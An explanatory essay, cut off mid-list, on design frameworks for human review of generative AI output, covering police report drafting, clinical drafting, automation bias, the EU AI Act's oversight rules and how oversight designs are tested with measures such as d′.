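# Human-centred design frameworks for human oversight of generative AI outputs

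## What it means to oversee generated output

Human oversight of generative AI means watching what a model produces and stepping in when the output is wrong. The output may be text, computer code, an image or a sequence of actions, such as a series of edits to a company's files. The usual advice to users is to check the answer before relying on it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that chatbot companies, industry guidelines and policy documents all repeat this advice, but that the products mostly lack the means to follow it. Human-centred design frameworks try to supply those means by setting out who should check an output and what that person needs to do it well.

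Police reports are one example of what checking generated output involves. Axon's Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body-worn camera and writes a report, which the officer then edits and approves. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, recount a case that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. According to the draft, someone with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats against (a woman's) life", but on the footage the woman said there had been no threats. An officer caught the error while testing the tool on a past case, in conditions about as favourable as any for catching errors.

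Hundreds of US police departments use Draft One. In a pilot in Warren, Michigan, officers had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves. Nearly all criminal convictions in the US come from guilty pleas, so a case often depends mainly on the report, with no trial at which a lawyer might play the recording.

### Why the false sentence is hard to see

Older AI systems mostly assigned a label or risk score to an input, such as a scan or a loan application, and the person overseeing them had one item to agree or disagree with. A generative model makes something new in response to a request. The user describes the result they want and leaves the method to the model. The same request can give a different result each time, which Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) call generative variability in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*. A careful check of one output therefore does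 not show that the next is acceptable, even if the request was the same.

Long text and code also tend to have no single correct version. Two officers could write quite different reports of the same call and both be accurate, though neither could truthfully include the threats. The reviewer (the person who checks a particular output and accepts, corrects or rejects it) therefore has to test the draft piece by piece instead of comparing it with an answer key.

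The wording does not help either, because the output is "fluent whether or not it is correct" (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 2026). A hallucination, meaning invented or inaccurate content presented as fact, has the same grammar and even tone as the true sentences around it. Yet Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) makes the related point that advice from language models comes with a fluent explanation, which raises its credibility.

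Missing content is even harder to catch. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* tabulates error counts from several medical studies. In one, physicians reviewed 100 clinical summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found hallucinations in 2 and omissions in 25. In another, a much smaller model based on Llama 3 produced one fabrication and six omissions across 50 notes. Both models are now old, and current ones may well have lower error rates. Omissions remain difficult to catch, though, because a false statement is at least on the page, whereas an omission requires the reviewer to recognise what is absent, as *For the record* observes in a review of AI note-taking in healthcare. Someone who reads only the draft cannot do that.

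### Checking is different work from writing

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of a generative model as a cycle. The user writes a prompt with some intent, the model returns a response, and the user audits the response against that intent. The user may conclude that the response is satisfactory, that it contains a mistake, or that the intent itself was mistaken and needs changing. For example, a manager who asks for a table of sales by region may realise from a correct table that they should have asked for sales by product.

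An officer who audits a generated report starts from finished sentences and has to check each one against memory or the recording, whereas an officer who writes the report starts from the incident and decides what to include. The order matters because people who see an AI system's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An officer who reads the word "threats" before recalling a conversation may remember it as more threatening than it was.

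Checking a machine's draft also differs from checking a colleague's. Gordon and colleagues note that a person reading a human-written summary has some sense of whether the author means well and what mistakes people tend to make. A supervisor may know that an officer is vague about times but careful with quotations, and so check the times more closely. Errors in generated text have no motive, and basic factual errors are more common than a reader used to human authors would expect.

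The work an audit takes depends on the output. Most people can judge a generated picture at a glance, for example by spotting a hand with six fingers, while several hundred lines of data-analysis code may need long inspection. The tool saves no time if auditing its output takes as long as writing it would have. This seems to have happened with Draft One. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* describes a trial of 85 officers and 755 reports, published in 2024 by the researcher Ian Adams and Matthew Barter, a police lieutenant in Manchester, New Hampshire. The officers who switched to AI saved no meaningful time. Barter thinks the likely reason is that they spent it verifying and correcting drafts, though they also still had to do data entry that the tool could not handle. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine,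 in a study that drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians.

Review can be well worth the time. *For the record* cites a comparison in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But organisations usually buy drafting tools to save time, and thorough review uses up the time saved. A survey by Stoiacovici and colleagues suggests that people skip some of the review. In early 2026 they questioned 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for clinical documents at least weekly, mostly ChatGPT. These regular users reported checking about 70% of outputs line by line, which leaves about 30% without a full check. Of the 56, 36 had met at least one error that could have affected a patient's care had it gone into the record. The figures are people's own estimates from one hospital,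 and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

### Oversight, reliance and automation bias

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has given somebody the job and trained them for it. "Intervene" means that this person understands enough to see that action is needed and has the power to take it. An officer who must approve forty drafts before the end of a shift, with no access to the recordings, meets neither condition in any useful sense, even if the department's policy promises oversight.

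Oversight is also broader than review. A manager who tracks error rates across a department oversees the system without approving any single report. With chatbots and drafting tools, however, the reviewer is very often the person who asked for the output and wants to be finished with it.

A good reviewer achieves appropriate reliance, which means accepting outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring a right one. Earlier researchers called these habits misuse and disuse, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that disuse often results from false alarms. People may also abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even where it outperforms them.

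Both parts of the definition are needed to describe good judgement. A reviewer can avoid wasting correct drafts by approving everything, or avoid letting errors through by rejecting everything, without exercising any judgement. A single generated draft may also contain forty true sentences and one false one. Approving it unchanged is overreliance on the false sentence, while discarding it is underreliance on the other forty. The reviewer should correct the draft, although this takes more work than approving or discarding it.

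Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, and to discount information that contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as an officer would by leaving the invented threats in the report. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Incorrect AI suggestions can greatly reduce the accuracy of the people reviewing them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was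 right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

That study used no actual AI. The researchers made up the suggestions, and each was a single category rather than a page of prose. The study measures how people respond to advice they attribute to a machine. Whether generated text makes the bias worse is an open question. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern because the language sounds so assured, but found no study that tested it directly.

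The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points to two causes of this bias: people overlook signs of an error, or they trust the machine's judgement over their own. It links both to a general preference for mental shortcuts. In the Romanian survey, users with more trust in the accuracy of generative AI checked a smaller share of its output. The correlation was modest (−0.31), and a survey cannot show which came first. Some of those users may have reasonably relaxed their checks because the drafts they had checked so far were good. The safety report adds that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. Designers can change at least two of these factors.

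### What makes a design human-centred

Weisz and colleagues describe a human-centred approach as designing for users, based on an understanding of their needs and difficulties, rather than for the technology and its capabilities. For oversight, this means starting from what a reviewer can notice, understand and do in the time available. Designers then judge the design by the results people get with it, as well as by the model's accuracy.

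A more accurate drafting tool can still leave more errors in the filed reports. Suppose one tool makes an error in 2 reports out of 100, and officers have grown so used to it being right that they catch neither. A second tool makes an error in 5 reports out of 100 but links every statement to the moment in the footage it came from, and officers catch 4 of the 5. The first tool puts twice as many false reports on file. The second might still be the worse purchase if following the links takes an hour per report or if officers begin striking out true statements, so a fair comparison has to include these effects too.

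### Where the ideas come from

Most of this vocabulary is older than generative AI. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where pilots supervise automated systems, and related work dealt with nuclear power and industrial production. In 1983 Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness fade, so that the operator is least prepared when they have to intervene.

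In 2019 Amershi and others at Microsoft published guidelines for human-AI interaction, with advice for product teams such as "Make clear what the system can do" and "Make clear why the system did what it did". Weisz and colleagues at IBM, who published their own principles for generative applications, think this advice applies only partly to generative AI. Making clear what a system can do is hard when its makers did not anticipate all of its abilities. They also argue that the reasons behind an output matter less to someone who simply wants a good picture or paragraph.

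The second objection is fair for a person making a poster but much weaker for a person signing a police report, who needs to know where the sentence about threats came from. Weisz and colleagues also write that false positives and false negatives have no meaning in generative uses. That is right for a short story, but the distinction between a missed error and a false alarm still applies to a statement that somebody can compare with a recording.

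Work on checking generated output began to appear in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. *Co-audit*, an early example, grew out of a one-day workshop at Microsoft that May. Broader accounts followed, including the 2026 oversight framework by Gaube and colleagues, which came out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. Mitchell and colleagues, however, argue that current ways of building and deploying AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little human involvement, wear down the abilities that oversight depends on.

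### The working parts

The frameworks differ in emphasis but draw on the same components, which the police draft can illustrate. The first is specifying roles, which means the department decides who reviews the report, what training they have, and what authority they have to change it or send it back. Explaining means showing the officer some supporting detail or reasoning along with the draft. Supporting checks means making a statement easier to test against something outside the model, for instance by linking the sentence about threats to the matching stretch of audio.

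Routing means choosing which drafts, or which sentences, a person should check closely, since nobody can give all of them the same care. Modelling the reviewer means continually estimating the officer's expertise, trust or habits and adjusting what the system shows, so a recruit and a twenty-year sergeant might see different warnings. Sustaining attention means keeping the officer attentive in the months after installation, when the drafts have nearly always been fine and there are several hundred more to read.

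## What oversight frameworks specify

A police department could settle these working parts in a written policy, build some of them into the drafting software, or leave them to each officer. Published frameworks also work at different levels. Gaube and colleagues cover the whole organisation, describing who watches the AI system, what they look for and what power they have to act. The IBM principles by Weisz and colleagues are for people who design a product's screens and controls. Another approach comes from requirements engineering, in which analysts write down what a system must do before anyone builds it. The EU's AI Act adds legal duties. Some frameworks are narrower but more detailed. Oversight-by-design sets rules for escalating doubtful outputs to a person, and the adaptive framework by Tennakoon and colleagues combines error estimates with a model of the reviewer.

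### Who watches, and who can act

Gaube and colleagues divide the setting into a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer is the work that the AI system does or assists, and it includes the task, the AI system, the people who do the work and the organisation around them. The oversight layer has matching parts, which are the oversight task, any technology that supports it, the overseers and their organisation. In the paper's radiology example, a radiologist reads head scans for signs of bleeding with a tool that highlights suspect areas. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, using software that flags possible mistakes.

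The layers describe roles, and one person can hold several. A radiologist who overrides a tool's wrong highlight is both doing the task and overseeing the tool. In another of the paper's examples, an insulin pump automatically adjusts the dose of a person with type 1 diabetes, often while they sleep. That person is patient, operator and overseer, and can override the pump or check its glucose sensor against a finger-prick test.

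Most reviewers of generated text have two roles, and writing them down separately shows how they conflict. For example, an officer with an AI-drafted report has to both finish the report and check it. If the department sets targets only for finished reports, it is in effect asking the officer only to finish them.

Gaube and colleagues argue that the oversight layer usually needs at least three sublayers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, people review many outputs, often over days or weeks, then retrain the model, redesign the interface or change how staff use it. In compliance oversight, somebody enforces regulations and contracts. For example, a hospital compliance officer might read patient reports and order the hospital to have a model retrained.

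The main reason to separate these layers is that some faults can't be seen in any single output. In the paper's hiring example, a system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant. Transcription gets worse when the audio is poor, and worse still if the applicant's first language is not English, which can lower the score. A hiring manager who looks at one low score may find it plausible, but a technician who compares average scores across groups is much more likely to see the problem.

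Overseers in every layer follow the same loop of monitoring the system, assessing the risk, deciding what to do, intervening and monitoring the result. An intervention may simply be a message to another layer. For example, a radiologist cannot retrain a model but can report that it keeps mistaking calcium deposits for blood.

The most useful part of the framework is probably its list of preconditions, because it helps an organisation locate a failure. Monitoring has three:

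- The information that would reveal a problem is available to the overseer in time.
- The overseer detects it among everything else on the screen.
- The overseer interprets it correctly.

To intervene, the overseer needs the capability to act, which covers authority, skill, willingness, and an accurate grasp of the situation. The intervention must also be feasible, meaning that it exists, addresses the risk, and does not take so much time or effort that nobody will use it.

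### The template applied to replies to patients

The paper turns the framework into a template in which an organisation describes both layers and then the loop for each kind of oversight. The following illustration, which is not from the paper, applies the template to a clinic where a language model drafts replies to patients' messages from an online portal, and a doctor edits and sends the replies.

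Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The draft reply is yes, with the usual dose and a suggestion to take it with food. That would be reasonable advice for many patients, but taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

Under the task layer, the clinic would record that the goal is a correct and prompt reply, and that the risks include harmful advice and missed emergencies. It would record which parts of the medical record the model receives, since a model that never sees the medication list cannot take warfarin into account. It would also have to write down that doctors are expected to answer within two days and have no scheduled time for doing so. The loop might then look like this:

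| Step | Real-time: the doctor | Systemic: a clinical safety lead | Compliance: a compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Compares each draft with the message, medication list and recent notes | Checks a monthly sample of sent replies against full records; reads complaints | Reads incident reports and audit findings |
| Assess risk | Asks what could happen if the patient followed the advice | Looks for errors that recur, such as missed drug interactions | Compares actual use with medical, privacy and contract rules |
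| Decide | Sends, edits or discards the draft, or consults a pharmacist | Keeps, restricts or suspends drafting for some kinds of message | Accepts the current use or demands a correction |
| Intervene | Rewrites the reply before the patient sees it | Turns off drafting for medication questions; reports the fault to the vendor | Orders a change and checks that it has happened |

The warfarin interaction could go uncorrected if any of the preconditions is not met. The medication list may be in another program and so not available during the review. Warfarin may be on the screen, but as the eleventh of fourteen drugs, where a hurried doctor does not detect it. A newly trained assistant might read "warfarin" and not know that it matters. A nurse reviewing the drafts may spot the interaction but lack the authority to change advice about medication. If the software sends replies automatically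 after an hour, intervention may not be feasible.

Each of these failures needs a different remedy, because training would not help a doctor who cannot see the list and a better display would not help a nurse without authority. A clinic that had written only "a clinician reviews every reply" could not tell the failures apart.

In the systemic column of the illustration, the safety lead checks sent replies against the full record. A clinic could more easily have its software count how often doctors edit the drafts, but a low rate of editing could mean either that the drafts are good or that the doctors have stopped reading them.

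Gaube and colleagues applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. None of the four cases centred on generated text, though the radiology system in the diagnostics case also drafts a report. Teams of co-authors with expertise in each field filled in the template. Gaube and colleagues report that it clarified who was responsible for what, and that in the hiring case it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. They did not compare its effect on outcomes with that of another method or no template, so it is unknown whether organisations that use it catch more errors than those that discuss the same risks in an ordinary meeting.

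The completed forms also vary a good deal in precision. The air traffic case lists six things a controller can do with a recommendation, from accepting it to disabling the function. In the hiring case, the entry for how overseers decide refers to their training, duties and "own discretion", which gives a supervisor much less to check.

### Six principles for designers

The IBM principles by Weisz and colleagues concern what the clinic's doctor would see and be able to do on the screen. There are six, each with four strategies for carrying it out. Three of them rework familiar advice about AI for generative systems:

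- **Design responsibly.** Designers should solve a real problem for users and limit harm. This includes testing for harms such as bias or misinformation, and deciding whether to restrict abilities that the product does not need. A tool for replying to patients might refuse to write poetry, for example.
- **Design for mental models.** Designers should help users understand how the system behaves, including that the same request can produce different outputs. They should also have the system learn users' preferences and habits.
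- **Design for appropriate trust and reliance.** Designers should help users judge when to rely on an output. The strategies include explaining the system's limits, showing the source material behind an output, making clear what role the AI has in the work, and adding friction, meaning a deliberate obstacle that slows the user down at an important decision.

The other three respond to features that Weisz and colleagues consider distinctive of generative AI:

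- **Design for generative variability.** Designers should help users manage multiple outputs, for instance by saving earlier versions and pointing out how they differ.
- **Design for co-creation.** Users should be able to influence the output, through help with prompts, relevant settings and shared editing.
- **Design for imperfection.** Designers should make uncertainty visible, help users measure quality in terms suited to the field, and provide ways to repair an output and report faults.

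These principles can conflict when the user's main job is checking. A designer who follows the advice on variability might show the doctor three draft replies, which gives her three times as much to read. The extra drafts could still help if ibuprofen was allowed in one and another included advice to ask a pharmacist, because the difference would alert her to a possible mistake. If ibuprofen was allowed in all three, their agreement could make the mistake more convincing. Weisz and colleagues say that the principles are not hard rules and that designers must judge which ones apply, so the principles do not settle such conflicts.

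The team developed the set over four rounds. The first was a review of research and commercial products, which produced seven principles and 22 strategies. In the second, the team presented these at a workshop with about 50 attendees and published them in an internal IBM guide that more than 1,000 design practitioners viewed. Their comments led to a version with eight principles and 29 strategies.

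In the third round, 18 IBM practitioners from outside the immediate team, nearly all of them user-experience designers, tried the principles on nine products, including ChatGPT, Midjourney and GitHub Copilot. The aim was to find faults in the principles, whereas designers normally use guidelines to find faults in a product. Two people examined each product for about an hour. For each principle, they first collected examples with the strategies hidden, so that they might notice something the list had left out. They then uncovered the strategies, matched them to the examples, and rated how relevant and clear the material was.

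This round led the team to treat two principles, on exploring ideas and optimising a single result, as user goals. In the fourth round, two product teams used the principles in their own design work, which led to clearer wording.

The process provides reasonable evidence that designers can understand the principles and recognise them in real products. It provides little evidence that the principles improve oversight, because none of the rounds was designed to measure whether users caught more errors. Finding a strategy in ChatGPT shows that OpenAI's designers used it, but they may have done so for reasons other than accuracy. The evaluators had not designed the products, so they could not judge the strategies that concern the design process, such as testing for harms. Weisz and colleagues left those strategies to the two product teams.

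### From responsibility gaps to written requirements

*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) starts from the question of who is responsible for a mistake, which advice to designers does not settle. It presents a method for finding responsibility gaps before the software exists and writing requirements to close them. A responsibility gap is a situation in which nobody can fairly be held to account for what an AI system does, often because the person nominally in charge cannot control it or does not understand it.

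The worked example is an assistant that reviews contracts for a law firm. It flags risky clauses and suggests revisions, a paralegal approves or changes these, and a senior lawyer oversees the process. The analysis takes four steps.

The analyst describes the system by recording how often people can intervene (control, *C*), how much of the reasoning they can see (transparency, *T*) and any other relevant factors (*S*). Together these form a pattern, *P* = *C* × *T* × *S*, where the multiplication sign means "in combination with". Rating control and transparency as either high or low gives four basic patterns. The contract assistant is low on both, which Mao and colleagues call autonomous generation, and the analyst records the contracts' high sensitivity under *S*.

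A role (*R*) combines a person's authority (*A*), how they interact with the system (*I*) and other human factors (*H*) such as workload, written as *R* = *A* × *I* × *H*. Mao and colleagues identify five common roles: operator, reviewer, coordinator, maintainer and auditor. The paralegal is a reviewer, and the senior lawyer is a coordinator.

Each possible gap pairs a pattern with a role (*G* = *P* × *R*), and a table names a typical gap for each of the 20 pairings. The paralegal faces an "accountability gap", having to approve suggestions without enough evidence to judge them. The lawyer faces an "ownership gap", in which several people share responsibility and none clearly accepts it.

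The analyst uses an established method to turn the gaps into requirements. Mao and colleagues use goal-oriented requirements engineering, in which analysts identify a goal, refine it, assign each part to a person or system, look for obstacles and write requirements to remove them. In the example, the assistant must show sources, confidence indicators and short reasoning summaries, and keep detailed logs. The paralegal must confirm that each change has adequate support, and the senior lawyer must audit the logs periodically.

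The result is far more specific than "a lawyer reviews the output", but it also depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. The table defines the accountability gap as approving results that the reviewer has no authority to modify, whereas the paralegal in the example can modify them. She lacks evidence, which is closer to what the table calls an "informational gap" and lists under a different pattern. An analyst who took the table's wording literally might give her authority she already has and leave her without the sources she needs.

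Mao and colleagues tested the method with 24 people, 17 of them computer science students. Each participant analysed two hospital systems, one with ordinary goal-oriented requirements engineering and the other with the same method plus the new steps. One system was an assistant that works out a treatment plan with a physician and shows its reasoning and references. The other writes and sends follow-up messages to discharged patients without anyone checking each one. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the new method was better than the ordinary one on each of six dimensions.

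| Dimension | What it concerns | Mean rating | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether the analysis covers what it should | 4.33 | 23 of 24 |
| Consistency | Whether its concepts fit together | 4.04 | 22 of 24 |
| Process traceability | Whether each step follows visibly from the last | 4.08 | 20 of 24 |
| Feasibility | Whether the method is practical to use | 3.63 | 13 of 24 |
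| Representational traceability | Whether the documents link gaps to requirements | 4.46 | 22 of 24 |
| Conformance | Whether the documents follow the intended format | 4.17 | 21 of 24 |

A separate item on overall effectiveness averaged 4.33. Participants reported spending an average of 29.1 minutes on the baseline task and 30.6 minutes on the new one. Some nevertheless complained about the learning curve, which fits the lower feasibility score.

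These ratings are weak evidence that the method produces better requirements. Participants rated only statements that the new method was better, and people tend to agree with statements they are given. In the published procedure, everyone also uses the baseline first, although the paper describes the task order as counterbalanced. If the procedure is accurate, participants had half an hour's practice before they used the new method, and the new steps probably made it obvious which method the researchers had invented.

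Mao and colleagues did not compare the requirements that participants wrote with the two methods, explaining that each person had used the methods on different systems. But half of the participants took the systems in the opposite order, so about a dozen people probably analysed each system with each method. Graders who did not know which method each person had used could have compared the requirements for the same system.

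The scenario's system for writing follow-up messages would have been a good test. A coordinator receives reports on how many messages went out and how patients responded, and staff occasionally read a selection. But a patient given the wrong medication instructions might well be satisfied with the message. A grader could count how many participants noticed this and required somebody to check the instructions against the patient's record.

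### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include software for screening job applicants but not general writing assistants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the organisation that will use it, or both.

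The overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

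The first three abilities roughly correspond to the preconditions for monitoring in the framework by Gaube and colleagues, and the last two to the preconditions for intervention. Feasibility gets much less attention. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review, no maximum number of outputs per reviewer, and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider could give a hiring manager clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and an override button, and the manager might still approve every score. It is hard to determine from the article alone whether such a system "can be effectively overseen", and Gaube and colleagues note that regulators have trouble turning such requirements into testable criteria.

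Technical standards should eventually give providers more detail, but they are late. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cite this delay as one reason the compliance burden is heavier than expected. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 14 will therefore not apply to anyone for about another year.

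Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. Its second paragraph requires providers of generative systems to mark outputs in a machine-readable format as artificially generated. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The mark identifies where a text came from but does not indicate whether it is correct.

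The fourth paragraph, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations to disclose that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. For instance, a news site that publishes an AI-written summary of a council meeting must label it unless an editor reviews it and the publisher takes responsibility for it. The rule does not cover the clinic's replies because they go to individual patients.

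Under Article 14, review is a safeguard that the provider must make possible, whereas under Article 50 it releases a publisher from the duty to tell readers that a text is AI-generated. Publishers therefore have a reason to say that review took place, and Article 50 itself does not specify how thorough it must be. An editor who skims the council summary for tone might miss an invented vote, and readers would then get the summary without a label or a proper check.

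### What a framework must state before anyone can test it

Weisz and colleagues advise designers to use friction to avoid overreliance. Their advice leaves open which outputs need friction, what form it should take and what the user should do differently as a result, so no experiment could show the advice to be wrong. If one kind of friction failed, a defender could say that another kind would have worked.

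The clinic could make the advice testable with a rule that locks the send button on any draft mentioning a drug until the doctor has opened the patient's medication list. The rule specifies who reviews, which outputs they review, what evidence they see and what they must do. The clinic would also have to define an error, perhaps as advice in a draft that a pharmacist with access to the full record would change.

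It would then need a prediction that could prove false. For example, doctors with the lock should catch more wrong drafts than doctors using the same tool without it, and they should not reject many more correct ones. The clinic should also decide in advance how much extra time it will accept. If doctors learned to open and close the list without reading it, they would catch no more errors than before, and the rule would have failed.

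A framework must also specify what kind of success oversight should achieve. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding kinds. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to rely on the system appropriately, ideally so that the two together do better than either alone. The lock could succeed at error detection and still fall short of synergy if doctors made fewer mistakes when writing replies from scratch than when correcting drafts.

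The definition of oversight also requires that harms become less likely and less severe. Serious harm from a single reply is rare enough that one clinic might wait years to see a difference, so a test will usually have to count the errors reviewers catch instead. The framework should then state the conditions under which the result is expected to hold, including the reviewer's workload. A doctor who checks sixty drafts a day may not read the medication list every time, though they might with ten.

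## How a design is tested against its alternatives

The clinic could learn what the lock on the send button adds by comparing doctors who have it with doctors who use the same tool without it. It would need other comparisons to learn whether the tool is worth having, or whether a doctor's review improves the drafts.

### What each comparison isolates

Most experiments on how people review AI output use one or more of five comparison conditions. The table applies them to an imagined version of the clinic's tool that drafts a reply, adjusts its explanation to the doctor's experience, and locks the send button until the doctor has opened the medication list.

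| Comparison condition | In the clinic | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Doctors write replies without the tool | Whether the tool helps doctors at all |
| AI alone | Pharmacists grade the unedited drafts | Whether the doctors' review improves on the drafts |
| Answer without explanation | Doctors see only the draft | What the explanation and the lock add together |
| Fixed explanation | Every doctor gets the same kind of explanation | Whether adjusting the explanation adds anything |
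| Full design with one part removed | Doctors get everything except the lock | What the lock contributes |

Researchers often leave out the AI-alone condition, although it is usually the cheapest to run. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) discuss this condition for job tests in which candidates may use an AI assistant. A candidate who submits the assistant's answer unchanged will succeed on some share of attempts, which they call the task's AI floor. A score at the floor is no evidence that the person contributed anything. They add that testers must estimate the floor again whenever the model changes. The same applies to experiments on oversight.

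Removing one part at a time works best when researchers try every combination. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does this for an AI adviser that draws on several kinds of input. It compares a single merged recommendation with separate ones, each with and without an explanation. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with merged advice and 3.8 with separate advice. Comparing only the plainest and fullest versions would not have separated the effects of the two features. When the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The gain in appropriate reliance is therefore no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

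An organisation may also want to compare a new tool with the one it already has. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a chat assistant or a conventional dashboard. Those using the assistant reported less mental effort and completed the easier tasks faster, but neither tool was consistently more accurate.

### Caught errors, false alarms and d′

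The error detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers identify as wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject as wrong. Suppose reviewers check 200 outputs, 20 of them wrong, with one of two designs:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Correct outputs rejected | 18 of 180 (10%) | 72 of 180 (40%) |
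| Sensitivity (d′) | about 1.8 | about 1.5 |
| Rejected outputs that really were wrong | 14 of 32 (44%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |

Design B has the higher detection rate, but its reviewers also reject far more of everything. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", separates the ability to tell right from wrong outputs from a general readiness to reject. It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it is. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, though the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a personal threshold. If the impressions in each group follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

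d′ = z(error detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. For design A, d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. For design B it is 1.28 − (−0.25), or about 1.5. A reviewer who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of zero.

Design B's reviewers are thus more suspicious than design A's but slightly worse at telling errors from correct outputs. If design A's reviewers became suspicious enough to also catch 18 errors, the theory predicts that they would reject about 54 correct outputs, compared with 72 under design B.

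A clinic choosing between the designs as they stand should also consider how much harm each kind of mistake does. Design B catches 4 more errors but wrongly rejects 54 more outputs, so it is better if missing an error does more than 13.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is plausible for an error about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, but unlikely for a wrong appointment time. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, because Design A's reviewers decide correctly on 176 of the 200 outputs, while someone who approved everything unread would be right on 180.

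With only 20 wrong outputs per design in the example, the difference in d′ has a standard error of about 0.5, nearly twice the difference itself, so a second run could easily favour design B. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, analysts also have to adjust the counts slightly when a reviewer catches every error. In a small test, this adjustment can noticeably change the result.

Designs can also change the reviewer's threshold without changing accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation, one by itself, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group had the exploration tools but no recommendation. The AI material came from GPT-4, and the researchers set its accuracy at 70%.

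Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but all three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence than people without AI to say that a theme was present. The shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. The group with tools but no recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people without AI. An experiment that measured only accuracy would have missed these differences. In the forensic work that inspired the task, a lower threshold would mean more false matches to suspects.

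### Whether the advice changed anyone's mind

A doctor who approves a correct draft may have learned something from it or may have known the answer already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these cases by asking people for a judgement before they see the advice and another afterwards. They then calculate two measures:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
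- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person keeps their answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

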